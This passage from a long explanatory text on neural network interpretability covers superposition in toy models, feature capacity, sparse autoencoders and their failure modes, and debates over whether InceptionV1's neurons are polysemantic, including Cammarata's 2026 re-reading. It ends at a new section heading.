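the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all features and inputs. Without the ReLU, it would never pay to store more than m features, because the overlaps would cost more than the extra features gained. Such a network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it can set a small false reading to zero.

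### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons on five equally important features, each present in 5 per cent of inputs. The best solution arranged the features as a regular pentagon. Each feature is an arrow in a plane whose coordinates are the two hidden neurons, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1, the overlap between any two is the cosine of their angle, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap with one neighbour. If every feature present has the value 1, the outputs are as follows.

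| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, its total is 1 − 0.309 = 0.69. Features 2 and 5 get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and features 3 and 4 get −0.809 − 0.309, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output identifies the right feature but gives it a value of 0.69 instead of 1. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each adds 0.309 to the other's total, which cancels the bias, so the output is 1 for both.

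Features 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so each subtracts 0.809 from the other and both totals fall to −0.118. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its total is 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.31. The output therefore shows only feature 2, which is absent from the input. A better second step would not help, because the hidden neurons' values, 0.19 and 0.59, are the same as feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.62. When all five features are present, the arrows cancel and the hidden neurons have the same values as when no features are present.

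Sparse inputs make such errors rare. If each feature is present independently in 5 per cent of inputs, about 1.1 per cent of inputs contain two non-neighbouring features and no others. If each is present in 1 per cent, that falls to 0.05 per cent. If each were present half the time, half of all inputs would contain three or more features and the pentagon would be nearly useless. Hinton and colleagues had also made sparsity a condition for distributed codes.

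The arrows in trained pentagons are slightly longer than 1, which makes up for what the bias removes. For example, with a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, the network outputs exactly 1 for feature 1 when only that feature is active. The extra length also raises the false reading of feature 2 from 0.31 to 0.45.

The neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. If feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for features 1 to 5. A value of −0.81 could mean feature 3 or feature 4, and only the second neuron's value distinguishes them. This network has a single hidden layer of two neurons and has never processed text, so a network can have polysemantic neurons without being deep or trained on language.

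The network as a whole is not opaque, however, since a page of arithmetic explains every output, including the wrong ones. This is consistent with Søgaard's hypothesis. The arithmetic is easy because the features are the inputs, so we already know what they are. Nobody has a list of the features in a large network, so an analyst looking at two neurons there would first have to discover that they encode five features.

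### Sparsity and the phase change

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 5 hidden neurons on 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones without overlap. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, with the less important ones sharing space first. The arrows of these features initially formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and then other shapes.

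The smallest case has two features and one hidden neuron. The neuron can store only the first feature, only the second, or both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. They found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. A neuron that stores only the first feature is wrong whenever the second is present, so its expected loss is p. A neuron that stores both features with opposite signs is wrong only when both are present, because h is then 0 and both features read as absent. Its expected loss is 2p², which is lower than p when p is below ½.

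If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, the loss becomes I·p without sharing and (1 + I)p² with sharing, so sharing is better if p is below I/(1 + I). For a feature a tenth as important as the other, the threshold is about 9 per cent. Both losses change smoothly with p, but the better arrangement switches abruptly at the threshold, where the losses are equal. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice and water.

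The networks can also compute with features in superposition. Another experiment trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method needs two neurons per feature. With dense inputs each neuron served a single feature, but with sparse inputs neurons served several.

In one trained solution, a neuron had input weights of 2 for the first feature and −½ for the second, and output weights of ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's value is 2. This gives the correct output of 1 for the first feature but a false output of 4 for the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. An explanation of either neuron by itself would be wrong about what the pair does.

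### How much of a neuron each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room a feature takes up. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

A feature that overlaps with no other feature has capacity 1, and one that the network doesn't represent has capacity 0. In the pentagon, the sum in the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of hidden neurons, and the total can't exceed that number.

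Elhage and colleagues calculated the same quantity, under another name, for networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms. Elhage and colleagues suspected this regularity was partly a quirk of the toy model.

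Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total divided among features. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares space. Call this reduction, per unit of capacity, λ. A feature gets a full dimension if its reduction would be above λ even at capacity 1, and nothing if its reduction would be below λ even at capacity 0. They solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Let v be a feature's importance and k its kurtosis, which measures how much of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. The feature gets a full dimension if v is above λ, a share if v is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, and nothing if v is lower.

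The range of importance over which features share capacity disappears when their kurtosis, k, is 3 or less. Suppose a feature is absent 95 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. Its kurtosis is 1/0.05 = 20, so features like it share capacity if their importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. If the feature were present a third of the time, k would be 3 and no features would share capacity.

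Scherlis and colleagues found that architecture also affects how common polysemanticity is and how features are arranged. In the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, features form small groups that don't interfere with one another, while in the squaring network all the overlapping features form one large, less ordered group. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

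These results support the view that the type of network affects how legible it is, but the types compared differ in their activation functions and wiring, not in whether they handle language, images or chess. Training data may better distinguish language models from image and chess networks, because sparsity drives superposition and many facts in text are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names occur in far fewer than one in a million tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

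### Correlated features and wider layers

In most of these experiments the features occur independently, which is unrealistic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random numbers with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words. Each input recorded which of those words appeared in a passage. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Overlap can be useful when features tend to occur together. In the pentagon, for example, the network reconstructs features 1 and 2 more accurately when both are present than when only one is.

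Words of similar meaning formed clear clusters when the network had only 200 hidden neurons. The clusters weakened at 800 neurons but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which Hinton had used on his family-tree network. So both size and training affect how a network arranges the same data.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) links superposition to the way loss falls as models get larger. Among n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). This minimum is 0.61 for five directions in a plane, but only 0.015 for 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, which are roughly the numbers for a language model's vocabulary. Squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m, and Liu and colleagues found that the toy model's loss does too when it stores all its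 features in superposition, across a wide range of feature frequencies. When it stores only the most frequent features, the loss depends on how common the dropped ones are.

They compared this with four families of open language models, where the loss fell roughly as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This is decent evidence that language models use superposition where they turn their internal state into words. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison does not cover the layers in between or prove that overlap causes the scaling.

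Size has a different effect here than in Søgaard's argument. A wider layer can store the same number of features with less overlap, which would make them easier to tell apart. The network may still be harder to read, because a wider layer can also store more features, and someone has to find them all. At the same width, the toy models with more superposition had lower loss, which suggests that a more legible network of the same size would often perform worse.

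### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Two features can have directions that are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. If the first feature gives the two neurons the values (0.71, 0.71) and the second gives (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't overlap, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. In the basic toy model the hidden neurons are linear, so rotating W leaves the outputs unchanged and training doesn't favor aligning features with neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many neurons came to represent a single feature.

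Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are more than enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Training starts from random weights, and a neuron that happens to respond most strongly to two features may end up representing both. In a layer of m neurons, the chance that two given features start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about eight of the 32,640 pairs of features would start this way, although there are 16 neurons for every feature. Pressure towards sparse neuron values can then keep both features on the same neuron.

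Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise as a cause, and Marshall and Kirchner (2024) explain why it might favour codes that spread information over many neurons in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random fraction D of neurons at each step. After N such layers, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, while a spread-out code can keep 1 − D. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps about 11 per cent of its capacity, while the spread-out code can keep 80 per cent. If this account is right, deeper networks favour spread-out codes more strongly, at least when they are trained with dropout.

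Some codes don't use one direction per feature. A single neuron could store two digits as one number, so that 37 means a 3 and a 7, but a weighted sum followed by a ReLU couldn't separate them. Elhage and colleagues note that a network could unpack such codes over several layers, but expect this to be inefficient. Shi and colleagues describe milder cases in language models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, where the position on the circle indicates the day.

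According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Researchers also dispute whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real image classifiers. The cause matters because polysemanticity that comes from a rotation or an accident may be avoidable without hurting performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) kept the architecture and task the same and found that starting training with a negative bias produced more neurons with a single meaning without raising the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. The legibility of the network therefore depended on where training started.

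### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds more features than neurons, rotating the axes won't separate them, because m neurons have only m axes. Researchers instead train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, on values recorded from the layer. It maps these values to a much wider layer, where each feature can have its own neuron.

The encoder comes first. It takes the list h of neuron values from one layer of the model and computes

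z = ReLU(Uh + b).

The list z is much longer than h, and its entries are usually called latents. The bias and the ReLU keep most of them at zero for any one input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original values as

ĥ = Dz + c,

where each column of D is the direction that one latent stands for and c is a constant. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes a poor copy, the second penalizes activity in the wide layer, and λ sets the balance between them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the second term as a competition in which a latent has to improve the copy enough to justify how active it is. No one labels the features in advance, so after training, researchers look at the inputs that switch a latent on and try to name what those inputs have in common.

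For the pentagon, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have five latents, one for each arrow. If h is (1, 0), only the first latent would switch on, and the analyst could read "feature 1" directly. If features 1 and 3 are both present, h is the same as for a weaker feature 2. The model has lost the information that distinguishes these cases, so the autoencoder can't recover it, and the penalty favours the explanation with one active latent over the correct one with two.

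The penalty also makes the values of correctly active latents too small. If a latent should have the value a but has the value z instead, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents and dropping the penalty.

A more awkward error occurs when features form a hierarchy. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and a picture contains a dog. Two separate latents, each with the value 1, incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One latent that points halfway between the two directions, with the value 1.41, makes an equally good copy with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dog latent that includes "animal", and the animal latent stays off for dogs. An analyst who named that latent "animal" from the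 pictures that activate it would wrongly expect it to activate for dogs too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces this problem, called absorption, to the sparsity penalty and notes that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not resolve it. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that latents themselves become polysemantic when features often occur together, even if those features aren't correlated.

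Researchers also choose the number of latents, so a dictionary of a million latents does not show that the model has a million features. Shi and colleagues report a theoretical result that even the best autoencoder of a standard kind recovers the true features only if they are very sparse. The method assumes that each feature is a single direction within one layer, so it splits a circular representation of the weekdays into separate pieces and can miss a feature that develops over several layers.

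Even if an autoencoder copies h closely, its latents may not describe the model's computation. A latent can match a property that people recognize even though later layers don't use it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A stronger test is to change one latent, pass the altered copy of h back into the model, and see whether the output changes as it should if the proposed explanation is right.

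## InceptionV1: the image classifier that made neurons look tangled

The idea that a trained network's neurons are hopelessly mixed up comes largely from one image classifier, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. It takes a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns it to one of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 22 weighted layers contain roughly seven million weights. It doesn't process language, so whatever makes it hard to interpret can't be unique to language models.

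### Neurons in an image network

Each neuron in InceptionV1 applies one small table of weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of values instead of a single number. A vertical-edge neuron, for example, has high values wherever the picture contains a vertical edge. Papers on image networks often call these neurons channels. Most of the neurons belong to nine blocks, labelled 3a, 3b, 4a and so on up to 5b. The blocks have 5,488 output neurons in total, from 256 in 3a to 1,024 in 5b.

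The usual reason for studying neurons one at a time is that a neuron's output may well be a meaningful variable for the layers that use it (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*).

This works well in the early blocks. Block 3b has a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* uses them as a test case in the dispute over whether neurons mean anything, because artificial curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. A researcher can rotate a drawn curve and see one neuron's value fall as the value of the neuron for the next angle rises, then follow the weights back to the input to see why.

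InceptionV1's neurons became harder to interpret the further they were from the pixels, and early researchers found almost none in the last layer that were easy to interpret. The model therefore seemed to fit the theory that opacity comes from depth.

### Feature visualization

The main tool for reading the deeper neurons was feature visualization, which creates a picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. It uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The computer starts with random noise x, runs the network, and calculates how the neuron's value a(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the value,

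x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size, and repeats this hundreds of times.

If a neuron has no hidden layers below it, so that a(x) = w·x, and the picture's overall contrast is fixed, the picture that activates it most is the weight table w itself. Deep networks have no such formula, and the plain method tends to produce fine-grained static that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers fixed this by shifting, rotating and resizing the picture a little between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also made it harder for fine static to accumulate. The results are often striking pictures of fur, wheels or eyes.

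A second method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These are real pictures, but the top nine out of a million show only the extreme end of the neuron's range and little about the moderate values it has most of the time.

This weakness is worse in feature visualization. Suppose a neuron's value is 10 times the strength of a V-shaped outline plus 2 times the strength of whiskers, with both strengths between 0 and 1. The outline accounts for nearly all of the neuron's behavior on ordinary photographs. The optimizer still adds whiskers to the image, because they raise the value from 10 to 12. An analyst who sees a whiskered V will probably label the neuron "cat".

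Two experiments had already cast doubt on these pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people predicted which of two photographs would activate an InceptionV1 neuron more strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time after studying synthetic pictures of what the neuron responds to and 92 per cent after studying real photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that synthetic pictures pass through the network along different routes from real photographs, so the synthetic pictures may not reveal what a neuron does in normal use.

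Researchers also made pictures of combinations of neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* takes millions of sets of neuron values from InceptionV1, averages similar ones, and creates a picture for each average. The pictures form a map with regions for animal ears, buildings, food and watery backgrounds, and the map shows which category each region most supports. Readers can use it to see what the network represents without assuming that each neuron has its own meaning.

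### Network Dissection and the rotation test

Feature visualization leaves the naming to a person. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues at MIT developed, automates it with photographs in which people have outlined and labelled every object, part, material and texture. For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It marks the areas above that threshold and compares them with the labelled areas for every concept c:

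IoU = (area both marked and labelled c) / (area marked or labelled c),

with both areas added up over all the photographs. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The method counts a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a generous limit.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this to test whether the individual neurons matter or whether any direction in the space of neuron values would be equally readable. They multiplied the list of neuron values h by a random rotation Q. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo it:

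Wh = (WQᵀ)(Qh).

The rotated network makes exactly the same decisions, but each new neuron is a blend of all the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell as the rotation increased. So training had aligned many concepts with single neurons, although the network could have worked equally well without this alignment. The result fits what Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks, where a ReLU on the hidden layer made features align with neurons.

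*What One Neuron Knows* summarizes later work by Bau's group, which switched neurons off to see whether they influence the output. A network that recognized ski resorts had separate neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses. When the group set these neurons to zero, the network could no longer recognize ski resorts, so in this case the labels helped explain its decision.

Network Dissection's weakness is its fixed list of labels. It can't recognize a neuron for a V-shaped outline unless someone has labelled V-shaped outlines.

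### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying networks the way biologists study cells, by examining single neurons and the weights between them. They found many parts of InceptionV1 that made sense, including the curve detectors. They also reported two findings that made the rest look much harder to understand.

One was neuron 55 in block 4e, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these things had nothing in common, because feature visualization showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and no subtle shared property. Their case that the neuron was polysemantic therefore depended on the accuracy of those pictures.

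The other was a circuit, a set of connected neurons that carry out one computation. A neuron in block 4c responded to cars, and its weights made sense, combining windows at the top, wheels at the bottom and car bodywork. But the next block seemed to have no car neuron. The 4c neuron's strongest connections led to neurons that appeared to detect mainly dogs.

Olah and colleagues thought this circuit was more informative than the cat-and-car neuron. The network had a neuron just for cars and then appeared to spread the car feature over dog neurons, so a failure to learn to separate cars from dogs would not explain the mixing. They proposed that the network was saving neurons. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same part of a photograph, so later layers could recover "car" from the pattern over the dog neurons. They called this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues later tested the idea in toy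 networks.

If InceptionV1 does this generally, reading its neurons one by one is the wrong approach, and an analyst must first separate the features with something like a sparse autoencoder.

### Cammarata's re-reading

In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped find the car-to-dog circuit, withdrew that interpretation. He argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, though he describes the essay as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company.

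According to his new account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape. A report on the essay by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, and jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower its activation. The flames and water are good evidence for the V, because nobody would have predicted them from the idea that the neuron detects cats and cars.

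Cammarata's team checked both ends of the neuron's range, which is possible because the total inside a neuron can be negative before the ReLU sets it to zero. The round shapes help identify what the neuron measures, but if a wheel and a blank wall both leave it at zero, its output to later layers is the same for both.

Leiphone attributes the old mistake to how feature visualization interacts with the training data. Roughly 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so the network has many neurons for fur, snouts and whiskers. An optimizer seeking the highest value easily picks up these details and then can't get away from them. The team changed the method so that the synthetic image had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs, which remedies the problem that Geirhos and colleagues had measured.

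The supposed dog neurons in the car circuit also turned out to have a different role. Cammarata's team traced the signals and switched off connections, and concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. Their signal goes to later neurons that deal with cars and to others that deal with dogs.

For this to be superposition, some later neuron should also recover "car" by responding to that particular combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata says that none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit the 2020 team showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. A single circuit is very weak evidence for a general claim about how image networks store concepts. His objection does not affect the toy networks, where anyone can calculate the overlaps.

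On the new reading, InceptionV1 still uses a distributed representation. It represents a car seen from the front as a pattern over several neurons, such as those for wheels, bodywork and facing the camera, and each of these neurons also helps represent other things. A person can state what each one means, as with several neurons in Hinton's family-tree network. If Cammarata is right about these two examples, they show distributed representation without the arbitrary mixing that would make it unreadable.

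### Retraining with later architecture

The re-reading covers one neuron and one circuit, but Cammarata also makes a larger claim about whole networks. He accepts that the deep layers of the original InceptionV1 are messy. He attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says that weak tools then made them look worse. He reports that with architectural improvements made since 2014, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

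Leiphone names ConvNeXt as an example of the modern architectures. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network of 2022 that differs from InceptionV1 in many ways. It filters each channel separately with larger tables of weights before mixing the channels, rescales the values inside each block, and replaces the ReLU with a smoother curve. It also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

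h_new = h + F(h).

The residual connection is the most obvious candidate for the cause, although comparing InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each block has to reproduce any earlier information that later blocks need. A car signal in block 4c disappears unless block 4d has neurons that reproduce it. With a residual connection, the signal passes through unchanged if F adds nothing to it, and the block can use its neurons for new features. This would explain why the last layers of InceptionV1 overflowed, since they had to carry old information as well as compute new information.

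Residual connections can also take part in a computation that people can understand. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied how another network, a small residual one, recognizes an object at different sizes. In many channels, the input to a block responds to a small version of a pattern, and the block's own output responds to a larger version. Their sum responds to both. An analyst can explain this in a sentence, but only by looking at the two parts of the sum.

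The significance of the 99 to 100 per cent figure depends on what "easy to interpret" means. Leiphone describes the standard as finding a fairly clear explanation for each neuron. This is looser than requiring the explanation to predict the neuron's values on new photographs. People can find patterns in almost anything, so a neuron with a plausible description may still behave unexpectedly. Cammarata himself warns against putting much weight on a single score for how clean a network is.

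### What happens when there are too few neurons

The theory of superposition predicts more mixing when a network has fewer neurons for the same features. Cammarata tested this by training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small networks did not combine unrelated things but covered broader categories. In his example, a small network had one neuron that responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds.

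He also tried a more extreme version on the original architecture. According to Leiphone, he cut block 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier curve detectors, and two responded to round shapes.

The tasks are different, so these results need not contradict those from the toy networks. The toy networks had to return the value of every feature, and no two features belonged to a broader category that could stand in for both. A classifier can reduce its loss by identifying only a broad category. With 1,000 equally likely categories, the usual training loss is ln 1000 = 6.9 for a network that gives every category the same probability. The loss falls to ln 10 = 2.3 if the network can narrow the picture down to ten kinds of car but can't tell them apart, so identifying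 the broad category "car" removes two thirds of the loss. A small network trained on real pictures can therefore represent broad categories instead of using superposition, an option that the toy model leaves out.

The test on block 3b is less decisive than the 48-fold reduction suggests. Edges and curves occur in almost every photograph, so they lack the sparsity that favors superposition. Rare features, such as the markings of one breed of dog, are more likely to appear near the end of the network. The test across a range of sizes is better evidence because it constrains the late layers too.

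*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors at angles that no single neuron covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) searched image networks for directions that do not line up with neurons, and found some that were easier to interpret than the neurons.

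Cammarata's team found the opposite. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a forum summary of the essay, says that the autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. Leiphone reports that the autoencoders' features responded to a several times broader range of things than the original neurons did.

The extra curve detectors are weak evidence for superposition. A curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles activates both moderately, and an autoencoder with plenty of latents can assign a separate latent to that combination. In that case, the network represents the angle with two related neurons, which is a distributed code but not a mixture of unrelated things. The polysemantic neurons that Gorton split are harder for Cammarata to explain, because he would have to show that the parts are branches of one underlying concept.

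### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls his account of how a neuron can come to respond to things that look unrelated "recursive generalization." In his account, a neuron that responds to one thing starts during training to respond to something similar, then to something similar to that, as a branch puts out smaller branches.

Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends to other yellow things and, separately, to other round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. In a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata says that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find,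 they too had extended to related things in ways that made sense.

Under superposition, knowing one thing that a neuron responds to barely helps predict the others. If recursive generalization is right, a chain of similar things should connect any two that the neuron responds to, and the links should appear one after another during training. Recursive generalization also differs from the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues traced to random starting weights.

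People can connect almost any two things by a chain of resemblances, so a chain that someone constructs after training proves little. For example, flowers resemble broccoli in shape, and broccoli resembles a tree, which often stands next to a parked car. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training can show whether the intermediate steps occurred in that order. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next branch before it appears.

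Even if the chain is genuine, the neuron is still polysemantic by the usual definition. When it is on, an observer has to look at other neurons to find out whether the picture contains flowers, a dog or broccoli. But the analyst can tell from the neuron's history why it responds to all three, and so can study it directly without first training a second network to separate its meanings.

Other researchers were divided about how much follows from this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings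 of the best models. His objection is about the most advanced systems, so it could be true even if InceptionV1 were completely understood. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Are newer vision models easier to read?

In the largest human experiment, participants did not find neurons in vision models with later architectures easier to understand than InceptionV1's. The experiment, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), covered 767 neurons from nine models, including residual networks and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Participants studied pictures that activated a neuron strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures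 would activate it more.

More than 130,000 answers showed no benefit to interpretability from larger models or more training data. None of the newer models was easier to read than InceptionV1, and some of the latest seemed harder. An automated version of the test covered more than 70 million neurons in 835 vision models. Models that classify better tend to have neurons that are harder to read, and neurons also become harder to read as a model's accuracy rises during training. Leiphone, however, quotes Cammarata as believing that better models are easier to interpret.

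Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants were members of the public who saw a handful of pictures, while Cammarata has spent years on this kind of network and can trace circuits, run experiments and watch neurons develop. Part of the result would be expected under recursive generalization, because a neuron that keeps growing new branches becomes harder to describe from the few pictures that activate it most. Zimmermann and colleagues' models also differed in size and training data as well as architecture, whereas Cammarata says he kept size and training data fixed.

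But if only an expert with special tools can see that a neuron is clear, then "easily interpretable" means something weaker than it appears to. The human experiment also has an advantage over the essay's headline figure, because its participants made predictions that were either right or wrong. The obvious next step is to give people Cammarata's explanations of last-layer neurons, for both the original and the improved network, and see how well they predict the neurons' values on new photographs.

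Other work suggests that some neurons in modern networks do combine separate concepts. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that when one neuron responds to two concepts, each concept often produces a different pattern of values in the layer before. They used this to divide the neuron's incoming weights between several new neurons, each responding to one concept. The method works only if the earlier layer already represents the concepts separately, as InceptionV1 did with its car neuron. It doesn't explain why training combined them, so it is compatible with both superposition and recursive generalization.

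### Depth or architectural detail

Depth alone poorly predicts how readable these networks are. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the concepts for which a network had at least one detector, a 152-layer residual network had the most and AlexNet, with eight layers, had the fewest. They suggested that deeper networks allow more interpretability. Part of the difference comes from the number of neurons, since the layer they examined had 2,048 in the residual network and 256 in AlexNet. But VGG-16, with 16 layers and 512 neurons in the layer they examined, had detectors for more concepts than the 22-layer InceptionV1, which had 1,024 neurons. So neither depth nor width explains the order, and InceptionV1 did badly for its size.

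In the same experiments, adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the number of detectors without changing the network's depth. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values during training to keep them in a steady range. The proposed explanation is that this makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, so that concepts no longer line up with neurons. This result and Cammarata's retraining are fairly good evidence that the readability of single neurons depends on design choices that have little to do with depth. They are weaker evidence about which choices help, because the human experiment found no advantage for residual networks.

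Depth matters more for the next stage of an explanation. At its end, InceptionV1 averages each of the 1,024 neurons in block 5b over the picture, and a category's score is a weighted sum of those averages. If every neuron had a clear name, this sum would be long, but a person could read it item by item. But explaining why a neuron in 5b is on means going back to the 832 neurons in 5a, and then to the block before that. About 6 × 10²⁴ routes run from block 3a to block 5b through one neuron in each block, whereas the same 5,488 neurons in a single layer would provide only 5,488 routes. Most of these routes surely contribute almost nothing to any one decision, and the fewer that contribute substantially, the shorter an explanation can be.

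## Networks that do the same task with different internal workings

InceptionV1 and later image networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what makes one easier to understand than another. Small artificial tasks allow cleaner comparisons. Researchers can keep the task and data fixed, change one thing about the network, and often check the result on every possible input. They also know at least one correct way to do the task in advance, so they have some idea what to look for.

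### Addition on a circle

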